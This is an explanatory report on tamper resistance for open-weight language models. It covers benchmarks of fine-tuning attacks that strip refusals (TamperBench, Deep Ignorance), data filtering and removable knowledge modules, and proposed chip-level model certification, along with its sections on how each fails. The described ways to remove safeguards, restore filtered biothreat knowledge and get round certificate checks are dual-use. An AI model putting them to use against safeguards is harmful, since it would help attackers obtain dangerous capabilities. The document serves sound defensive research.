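Developers of such defenses had mostly tested them in their own ways, which made the results hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened, one of them using TAR.

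The testers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model. Two trained the model on harmless data, as a company might when adapting it to its business, and six trained it on harmful data. The ninth disturbed the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights. An automated search tried 40 settings for every pair of model and attack, for a total of 7,560 trials.

The testers scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with a harmful request and how specific and convincing its answer was. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam that covers many subjects. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original exam score, so a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. Without this limit, the search could lower Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%. A model damaged that badly complies with harmful requests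 but may not give much real help.

Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for every model and reached 0.86 to 0.90 among models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defenses. An attacker could use any of the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning, which averaged between 0.76 and 0.84. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though less. A high final score doesn't always mean that a strong safeguard failed, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering.

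TAR did best of the five hardened versions, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, its exam score was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without TAR. About 8 points of that 27-point loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few people would choose a model that has lost more than half its score for a modest gain in tamper resistance, especially when they can download the original.

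Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses to each of three models. On two models, four defenses changed average harmfulness under malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, yet the attacked models were still mostly harmful. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

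The defenses did better against a weaker attacker, who could train for at most 64 steps on data of which only 2% was harmful. The testers tuned two of the defenses for this attack and then searched again for the best attack settings. These were the clearest improvements:

| Model and defense | Weak attack, no defense | Weak attack, tuned defense | Full attack, tuned defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with Booster | 0.56 | 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
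| Llama-3-8B (base) with Booster | 0.56 | 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version of TAR | 0.39 | 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

The weak attack resembles something that could happen by accident, such as a company fine-tuning a model on thousands of customer messages without noticing that a few dozen are abusive. A fall from 0.56 to 0.07 would help that company, but the defense would hardly hinder anyone who deliberately used the full attack.

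In TamperBench's early tests, with 30 trials each, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93 (higher is less safe), compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Under a second attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and the smaller Qwen model 0.89. TamperBench did not cover the leading open models, which are many times larger. It also tested only defenses based on refusal, so its results don't show whether a model can be safer because it never learned the dangerous material.

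### Thousands of steps or several hundred?

Casper and colleagues found a large gap between what developers of defenses report and what outsiders can confirm. Developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but in other researchers' tests, the best defenses have withstood only around several hundred fine-tuning steps. Models with longer-lasting defenses tend to lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

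Part of this gap may come from a difference in units. Hossain and colleagues restate the developers' claims as thousands of steps, but a step usually covers several examples. At eight examples per step, 10,000 examples take 1,250 steps, which is still more than outside testers have found but narrows the gap.

Most of the rest probably comes from the attacker's freedom to choose settings. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a TAR-protected model at five speeds, where a higher speed changes the weights more at each step. At the slowest speed, the model's accuracy on questions related to biological weapons rose only from 29% to 31% after 510 steps. At each of the other four speeds, it passed 60% within about 66 to 126 steps. A tester who tried only the slowest speed would have concluded that TAR survives 500 steps.

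*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests of TAR and another defense, in which Qi and colleagues overturned the original conclusions by changing factors such as the random seed, the training software or the data. A developer has to anticipate all these variations, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Even the larger claims, if true, would not make attacks expensive. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether difficulty getting suitable training data would slow attackers down.

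### Why defenses wear off

Zloczower and colleagues looked for a common reason behind these failures by surveying fifteen defenses, which followed two broad strategies. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. Others let it learn but try to make its general abilities collapse in the process, which would leave the attacker with a useless model. Stanford HAI described an early version in 2023, a "self-destructing" model that performed a harmful task little better than an untrained model after tampering.

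The fifteen methods rely on four kinds of training, each of which has a limit:

| What the developer trains the model to do | Where the protection can run out |
|---|---|
| Keep refusing after small changes to its weights or internal signals | The attacker makes larger changes |
| Turn its internal signals about harmful topics into something like noise | Further training builds usable signals again |
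| Keep refusing, or break down, after a short simulated attack | The real attack goes on for longer |
| Lose general ability as it gets better at harmful tasks | Further training weakens the link between the two |

The developer has to choose a defense before publishing the weights. The attacker then decides how long to train, and nothing in the file can stop the training. Zloczower and colleagues offer one possible mechanism for how defenses slow an attacker, though they don't claim that it explains every defense. In their picture, the released model starts in the middle of a flat plain, where harmful training makes little progress because there is no slope to follow. A larger plain takes longer to cross, but the attacker can keep training until the model reaches a downward slope.

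To test the idea, they applied six of the defenses to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then attacked each pairing with continued training at three speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. They didn't adapt the attack to any particular defense.

All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start. Their scores on the 0-to-1 scale rose by an average of 0.372, with individual increases between 0.022 and 0.520. At the highest speed, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended version reached 0.528. One defended version of Llama 2 rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and even improved on tests of general ability.

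One defense, VAA, did hold on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any attack speed. But the defense lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, and the score fell to 0.378 by the end of the fastest one. On Qwen3-8B, the same defense let harmfulness rise to 0.363 before it fell back to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, so an attacker might not want the resulting model. The researchers ran each combination only once, used a single collection of harmful examples and tested no noise-type defense. The experiment also doesn't show whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack.

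Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove by simulating longer attacks during training. Running a new attack for every small adjustment to the model takes a lot of computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defense that reduces this computation by running one long attack, recording how much it shifted the weights, and reusing that shift for many adjustments.

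PATCHER beat ordinary safety training and three specialized defenses in its developers' main tests, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After one attack, the PATCHER-trained model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in one test set, against 56% with ordinary safety training. With different attack data, the figures were 71% and 76%. Across all nine combinations of attack and test set, the PATCHER-trained model complied with 16% to 71% of harmful requests. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in all nine. PATCHER's developers also give a mathematical bound on how well the simulation prepares the model for a real attack. The bound weakens as the real attack becomes longer than the simulated one, which fits Zloczower and colleagues' explanation.

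A proof by Rosati and colleagues gives reason to doubt that slowing the attacker can ever be enough. They developed a method that rescales parts of the weights so that the model gives the same answers but fine-tuning must take tiny steps to work. Applying it to a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. But they proved that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original speed, with computation that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of defenses that slow training down. The researchers still think such methods could help prevent accidental misuse.

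Some researchers avoid the problem by assuming that part of the model can be locked. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defense in which the developer protects a small, safety-critical part of the weights and lets users train the rest. The paper does not consider attacks that delete, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that these require far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. On a machine that the user controls, something outside the weights would have to enforce the lock.

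### Does a higher cost deter anyone?

Supporters of these defenses think they can be worthwhile without being unbreakable. Stanford HAI argued in 2023 that developers should look for ways to make it harder to turn models to harmful uses, even for people who have the weights. MacCarthy makes a related point about regulation in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), arguing that a safeguard shouldn't be left out just because someone can remove it. People can also get around the safeguards on hosted models, but hardly anyone concludes that those models should have none.

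This argument works well for individual users, since a person with limited skill might give up if removal took a week and cost $5,000. It is much weaker once people can share the modified models.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide users into four groups: ordinary users who don't modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. They consider the interaction between the groups more important than any one group, because ordinary users can download a model that a capable team has altered. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, helped write the framework, so this is also the view of a company that releases open-weight models.

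Defenders are at a disadvantage because one person can remove a model's refusals and share the altered copy, which makes the cost per user small if many people use it. The maker of one removal tool told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, or roughly 3,700 times each on average. If a new defense raised the cost of removal from $20 to $20,000, that would come to about $5.40 per download for a copy downloaded 3,700 times. In practice, the other users would pay nothing, because the person who made the copy would cover the full cost.

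A defense could still work if it made removal too expensive for anyone willing to share the result. Criminals have reasons to keep an altered model to themselves, and hobbyists who publish theirs may not have $20,000 to spend. Current defenses fall far short of that if tampering costs tens of dollars. Ordinary safeguards don't delay removal for long either. The same toolmaker claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

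Tse and colleagues see the risk from the largest models as concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models need servers. But this barrier comes from their size and shrinks as hardware improves. It also affects legitimate users just as much.

A defense that ruins the model when someone tries to remove its refusals would be more effective than one that only slows the attacker, because the attacker would have no good copy to share. VAA's results on Qwen3-8B hint that such a defense may be possible. But the defenses that have come closest so far also make the model worse for everyone else, so a developer who adopted one would risk losing users to a competitor who didn't.

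Altered copies shared online don't undermine protection against accidental loss of refusals, because a hospital or school that fine-tunes a model for its own purposes wants to keep the refusals and has no interest in those copies. Defenses that hold for 64 steps of training on slightly contaminated data could help such users now, provided they don't reduce the model's ability too much.

An altered copy can give people only the knowledge the model already had or has since been taught, so some researchers try to limit what the model learns in the first place. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering the original training data resists tampering better than removing knowledge afterwards, and that actively suppressing the knowledge during that training works better still. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in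 Open-Weight Models*, dispute that removing information guarantees it can only be recovered slowly.

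## Can a model be released without the dangerous knowledge?

A developer can release a model that lacks much of the dangerous knowledge in a field such as virology. In experiments so far, the computing needed to restore that knowledge would cost less than $100, so the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to find and choose suitable text for retraining.

### Nothing to unlock

In the 2023 demonstration, ten examples could undo a model's refusals because the model had already learned the answers. A model that was never trained on a subject can learn to stop refusing just as quickly, but its answers will be guesses.

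In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical passages from educational web text and trained models on the rest. One model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Anyone who wanted medical help from it would first have to train it on medicine.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model through "unlearning", but this tends to hide the knowledge more than erase it. Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unlearned models on medical articles until each predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most thoroughly filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned one.

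### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter worked in three steps:

1. Meta's Llama 3.3 extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms, from "coronaviruses" to "inactivated vaccine".
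2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents did not contain enough of them to need a closer look, and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier read the rest and estimated how likely each document was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed a document if the estimate was above about 1%.

Building the filter and running it on all the data added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The researchers erred on the side of removing too much. Their "strong" filter left out the third step and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, or 8 to 9% of the total. In a test that included web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The "weak" filter used the classifier in the last stage of training, which concentrates on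 high-quality text, and removed about 5% of the documents from that stage's data.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. In a second version, they didn't show the model the list of choices and checked which of the four answers it assigned the highest probability.

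| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat questions, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (plausible next events) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

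The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer choices were hidden. Their general abilities barely changed. The weak filter's better average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, so it is little evidence that filtering improves a model.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data can weaken the model more in related subjects than in distant ones. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, they found a slight loss in biology and none in other sciences or the humanities.

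O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers related to biological threats. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, and that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defenses had withstood.

A company that adapts a filtered model to its own business is also unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by mistake. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals when a dangerous topic comes up.

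### What it costs to put the knowledge back

A common rule of thumb gives the computing needed for training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the Deep Ignorance models, this gives 6 operations × 6.9 billion weights × 300 million tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations.

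That is not much for modern hardware. O'Brien and colleagues measured 5.58 × 10^14 operations per second on each of their Nvidia H100 chips, so a single chip would need about six hours. Their own training runs used about 8.3 operations rather than 6, partly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. At that rate the job would take almost nine hours. By comparison, the original training took about 15,600 chip-hours.

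Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, used the reported running times to reach a similar figure of about ten hours on an H200 (a related chip with more memory), or $50 at $5 an hour. They interpreted the 300 million tokens differently, as roughly the amount of training that restores the lost performance.

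The cost stays low for much larger models. If a filtered model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3 (104 billion) needed the same 300 million tokens, the formula gives about 93 chip-hours, or less than $500. In practice, training would be less efficient and would need many chips at once to hold the model. Nobody has tested whether a model of that size would need more or less text.

O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is a weak barrier and expect the training data to be the bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, so they infer that a good collection of training text might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help.

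This estimate could be too high, because the $200,000 also paid for test questions and material on other subjects, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database. But it could also be too low, because those papers are only a proxy for text that would really help someone build a weapon. Such text should be harder to find, and a person without training in the field couldn't easily tell good instructions from bad ones.

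O'Brien and colleagues ran another attack using 80,000 documents that their classifier had rated most relevant. The models learned less from these than from the same amount of text from the scientific papers, so an attacker who simply gathers web pages on the subject would make slower progress than one who knows the literature.

A filter that a developer uses to find and remove dangerous documents could also help someone who wants those documents find them. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the documents they had removed.

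As with removing refusals, only one person has to do the work if they share the retrained model. But far fewer people can assemble a good collection of papers on biological weapons than can run a refusal-removal tool.

### When the data is easy to find

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested filtering on protein language models, in a field where the data is public. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sequences of words. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and those predictions could also help someone design a more dangerous virus.

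The researchers trained such models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on data that left out proteins from viruses. In the largest model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins fell by 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

Retraining on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 chip-hours and cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. At present, a biologist who knows which public database to use could undo this safeguard in a day. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controls on access to the models or the data may also be necessary. They measured how well the models predict, and do not claim to know how much this would help anyone cause harm.

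In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi found that much less further training can undo the effect of filtering. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content for a model with 1 billion parameters. After training on about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly the length of a novel, the model could predict such articles as well as an unfiltered one.

They then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. This increased the text needed about 20-fold, to about 2.1 million tokens. An H100 could still process that in under a minute at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured.

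| Experiment | Model | Text that restored the lost performance | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion parameters | About 300 million tokens or more | Exam questions on biothreats |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion | Less than 1.4 billion tokens | Predicting viral proteins |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Language, 1 billion | 0.1 million tokens | Predicting medical articles |
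| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Language, 1 billion | 2.1 million tokens | Predicting medical articles |

The two filtered language models differ by a factor of about 3,000. Some of the difference probably comes from the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, but an exam question usually requires a particular fact. The subjects and model sizes also differ. A developer therefore can't assume that a filter will withstand training on 300 million tokens in another field.

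Rathi and Radford found, more hopefully, that filtering sets larger models back further. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and the pattern held whether they removed whole documents or only individual words and phrases. With words and phrases removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering was very sensitive to errors in labeling the text, but a developer with enough computing for training could make up for a poor classifier by using a stricter threshold.

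### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A company that also wanted to offer a full version to vaccine researchers would have to train a second model, which is very expensive for a frontier model. In July 2026, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al.) proposed a way to avoid training the second model, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). The technology company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

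GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer of the model for each dual-use subject. Training then depends on the text:

1. On general text, the model's ordinary weights learn as usual. The computer sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
2. On virology text, the ordinary weights and the virology module make predictions together. The module always learns from the result. The ordinary weights learn only some of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment.
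3. After training, the developer keeps or deletes each module.

In each layer, the modules simply add to the output of the ordinary neurons:

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + …

Here x is the signal entering the layer, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules allow 16 combinations. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete a module's weights from the file, because a user could change its m from 0 back to 1.

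*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, from a partly overlapping team, that also confined dangerous knowledge to removable weights.

Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a kind of text as well as an ordinary model did halfway through its training. In a small trial on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.99 on stories about aliens when its aliens module was kept. It scored 0.61 on one of the deleted topics, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without that topic.

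In the more realistic experiment, a model with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Deleting a module was nearly as effective as filtering at removing the model's ability to predict text on that module's subject, and it had little effect on how well the model predicted general text.

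The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens from the missing subjects. The models built with GRAM or filtering regained little of the knowledge, while a model that had undergone unlearning regained almost all of it. But O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as much text in their attack. Roland and colleagues call their own attacker limited and expect that more data would bring back part of the knowledge, as it can with filtering.

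Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models lost a larger share of the deleted ability. However, the researchers caution that larger models still know more about the deleted subject in absolute terms.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be true. Suppose an ordinary small model takes 100 units of compute to train and an ordinary large one takes 10,000. If deleting the virology module leaves the small model with a compute ratio of 0.5, it is as good at virology as the ordinary small model was after 50 units. If the large model's ratio is 0.1, it is as good as the ordinary large model was after 1,000 units. The deletion removed a bigger share from the large model but left it with more knowledge, and the remaining knowledge matters more to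 someone worried about misuse than the share removed.

GRAM most clearly outperformed filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. An ordinary filter treats unlabeled virology text as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM kept all its modules active for unlabeled text, and the relevant module absorbed much more of the material than the others did. Deleting the modules afterwards removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering had prevented.

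This matters because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly. But the researchers removed labels at random, while real labeling mistakes follow patterns. A classifier trained on English scientific papers might miss most lecture transcripts or most text in Russian. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and may never do so. The experiments measured how well the models predict text, not how well they perform real tasks. The researchers also have not worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions.

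### Documents and search tools

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when they were given the abstract along with the question. The user of a local model can give it a folder of papers or connect it to a search engine, and the developer cannot prevent this.

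Each question in that test had its answer in a single abstract, and the researchers designed the questions to be easy for anyone who had the abstract. The results show that a filtered model can find a fact in a text it is given, but not whether it could combine hundreds of papers into a working plan or notice when a paper leaves out an important step. Someone with no background in biology would also have to know which papers to supply, unless the model could search for them itself.

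Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at answering from the abstracts. But this protection failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts. Tse and colleagues recommend filtering as one of several defenses, partly because it can't stop a model from using dangerous material that someone gives it.

### Skills that are hard to leave out

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to guess the details of a laboratory method if it has never read about them. But it could learn from almost any part of the internet to be rude or to go along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. After harmful fine-tuning, the model scored 0.56 for giving harmful help, compared with 0.55 for the unfiltered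 version.

Computer security is especially difficult because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. A model that reads code very well may find flaws even if its training included no examples of attacks. Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether offensive hacking can be separated from defensive hacking.

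GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, so it doesn't show whether a model can be released without the ability to hack. A model could become worse at predicting such papers and still be able to break into a network. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed strongly on AISI's cyber ranges despite Moonshot's cuts to its hacking data, which suggests that removing hacking ability by cutting training data is hard to do well.

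Filtering can also fail in fields that seem better suited to it. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss ineffective, and other work in which filtering did not hold up for narrow scientific topics. They add that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and could then have to start again.

### The developer decides

Developers have filtered the training data of several released models. Evo 2's developers trained their DNA model without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms. ESM3-open's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for their protein model. Maiwald and colleagues also list Llama 3 and Gemma 3 among language models trained on filtered data, and Rathi and Radford believe that most leading companies do at least basic filtering.

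O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the major developers who mention filtering harmful content explain precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. A user who downloads such a model therefore can't tell how careful the filtering was.

Some of this filtering seems to have little effect on biothreat knowledge. On the same multiple-choice questions where the Deep Ignorance filters brought scores down to 34 or 35%, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 65% and Gemma 3 with 4 billion got 54%, despite whatever filtering their developers did.

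Filtering takes little extra computing, but a developer still has reasons to avoid it. An overcautious filter discards useful science, and a competitor that keeps that science may have the better model for biologists. GRAM could ease this problem because the developer could sell the complete version to vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. The developer would then have to keep the complete version from leaking.

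Filtering is harder to undo than a refusal, because undoing it takes knowledge of the subject as well as a computer. But instead of collecting thousands of papers to repair a filtered model with 7 billion parameters, a user can download an unfiltered one of similar size for free. Existing copies can't be withdrawn, so filtering can only withhold knowledge that today's open-weight models lack, and only for as long as every developer able to build a stronger model chooses to leave that knowledge out.

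## Could chips or operating systems enforce the rules?

A chip or an operating system can enforce a rule on a machine's owner only if the owner gives up some control over the machine. An owner who can choose every program that runs can choose one that ignores the rule. Phone and console makers already sell devices that deny owners this choice, and some of their locks have held for years. Most personal computers still let owners run any program they choose, and the open weights already in circulation will run on these computers.

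### How a machine checks its own software

These locks rely on digital signatures. A signer creates signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check them. To sign a file, the signer first computes its hash. Apple's photo system needed a hash that stays the same after small edits, but signatures need one that changes completely when a single bit of the file changes.

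Secure boot uses signatures to control what a machine runs from the moment it starts:

1. The manufacturer builds a small program and a public key into the chip, where nobody can rewrite them.
2. When the machine starts, this program checks the signature on the software that loads the operating system.
3. That software checks the operating system in the same way.
4. On a locked phone, the operating system then checks every app.

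Whoever holds the private keys decides what the machine will run. An iPhone has no setting that lets its owner turn secure boot off or add their own key. Most Windows PCs allow both, so secure boot protects their owners from malicious software without stopping them from running what they choose.

Even on an iPhone, the signatures cover programs but not model weights, which are data. An approved chat app can open a model file that Apple has never examined, much as a music app can play any recording. To control models, an operating system would have to check those files too.

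Protected execution keeps a running program's memory encrypted, so that even someone with the administrator password can't read or change it. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) compared ten AI chips and listed protected execution for only two, Nvidia's H100 and H200.

Remote attestation lets a chip prove to an outsider which software it is running. The outsider sends a random number. The chip hashes the software it has loaded, then signs the hash and the number with a private key that the manufacturer built in. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved software. The random number prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old answer.

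Companies already use this to reassure customers. A comment under the forum post *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* describes Tinfoil, which hosts open-weight models such as Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips and lets customers verify that it can't read their conversations. Enforcing rules on users would reverse the roles, because the user's own machine would have to provide proof to a regulator.

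Attestation only shows what a machine is running. A bank can refuse to serve a phone that fails the check, and this works because the customer needs the bank's server. A local model runs without a server, so its user can ignore a failed check unless the chip itself blocks the model.

### A chip that loads only approved models

The forum post proposes exactly that for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A GPU would not load a model without proof that it meets a safety standard. The post leaves parts of the design open, but a full version would work roughly like this:

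1. A developer sends a finished model to an approval body.
2. The body tests the model against the standard.
3. If the model passes, the body hashes the weights and signs the hash. This signed fingerprint is the model's certificate.
4. A user downloads the weights and the certificate.
5. Before the weights enter the GPU's memory, the GPU or its driver (the software that operates it) hashes them and compares the result with the certificate.
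6. If the two don't match, or there is no certificate, the model doesn't load.

The post's model for this is the certificate that a browser checks when someone visits a website. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a browser checks on behalf of a visitor who wants to know if something is wrong, whereas the GPU would check against the wishes of some owners. A website's certificate also shows little more than that the visitor has an encrypted connection to the site named in the address, so a fraudster can get one for a fraudulent site.

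The post suggests adding the check to CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its GPUs, since new cards generally need a recent version. Because CUDA's code isn't public, the author built a trial version using AMD's form of protected execution. The engineering is hard, but the author thinks incentives and industry agreement are harder problems.

### Where the scheme breaks

A GPU receives only arithmetic. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, as do weather forecasting and much image processing. Nothing about the numbers identifies them as a model's weights, so a program could present them as data for a simulation.

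If the GPU blocked only the fingerprints of known dangerous models, a user could get a new fingerprint by slightly changing one weight. Blocking everything without a certificate would also stop unrelated work such as weather forecasting. To avoid both problems, the GPU would have to accept work only from approved programs that report truthfully what they are loading, and those programs would have to run on an unaltered operating system. The restrictions would therefore extend beyond model files to the rest of the computer's software.

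Nvidia once tried to make a GPU recognize one kind of computation. In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying up cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers, so it designed the GeForce RTX 3060 to run at about half speed when mining Ethereum. The chip, its firmware and the driver were supposed to check one another. Within a month Nvidia accidentally released a test driver without the limit, and by May 2022 mining software could run most of the limited cards at full speed. Mining was easier to recognize than AI because every Ethereum miner performs the same fixed calculation.

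The certificates would also cause trouble for legitimate users. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint, and the post acknowledges that researchers and hobbyists could no longer run harmless fine-tuned models. Quantization changes it too, so every 4-bit copy for a laptop would need its own certificate. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, and reviewing a million at one hour each would take the approval body about 500 person-years.

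One concession in the post is to check only dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, an Anthropic category for models that need stricter protections. But a GPU can't measure how capable a model is while loading it. It could use the model's size as a proxy, if the software reported the size accurately, but small models keep getting more capable.

A certificate for the original weights also doesn't cover what happens once they are loaded. People often fine-tune by training a small add-on file that a program applies on top of the original model. The original would pass the check even when an add-on removes its refusals. TamperBench also includes attacks that disturb a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing the weights. The check would have to cover add-ons and every program that can reach those signals.

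Older GPUs would not perform the check. According to the post, the strongest future models will run efficiently only on recent GPUs, and clusters of old ones cost more. This is reasonable for the largest models, but small ones don't need a GPU. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 4 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Generating each token requires reading the whole model from memory, so a laptop whose main memory delivers 60 GB a second can produce up to 15 tokens a second on its ordinary processor, which is faster than most people read. AMD, Apple, Intel and Huawei also make chips that run language models, so an agreement with Nvidia wouldn't be enough. The post also points out that Nvidia has little reason to want one, because the check would restrict what its customers can do with its products.

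The weights that developers have already published are unencrypted, and any machine without the check will run them. A certificate scheme could make them less convenient to use on new hardware, but nobody can encrypt the copies that people already have.

The approval body would also be unable to certify that a model is safe, because, as the post concedes, nobody knows how to establish that. The post instead proposes that the body certify whatever the developer released and that the GPU reject altered versions. A certified model would be only as safe as the developer's safeguards made it. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, an unaltered, certified copy would still help an attacker. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals by asking again, which would work just as well on a certified copy.

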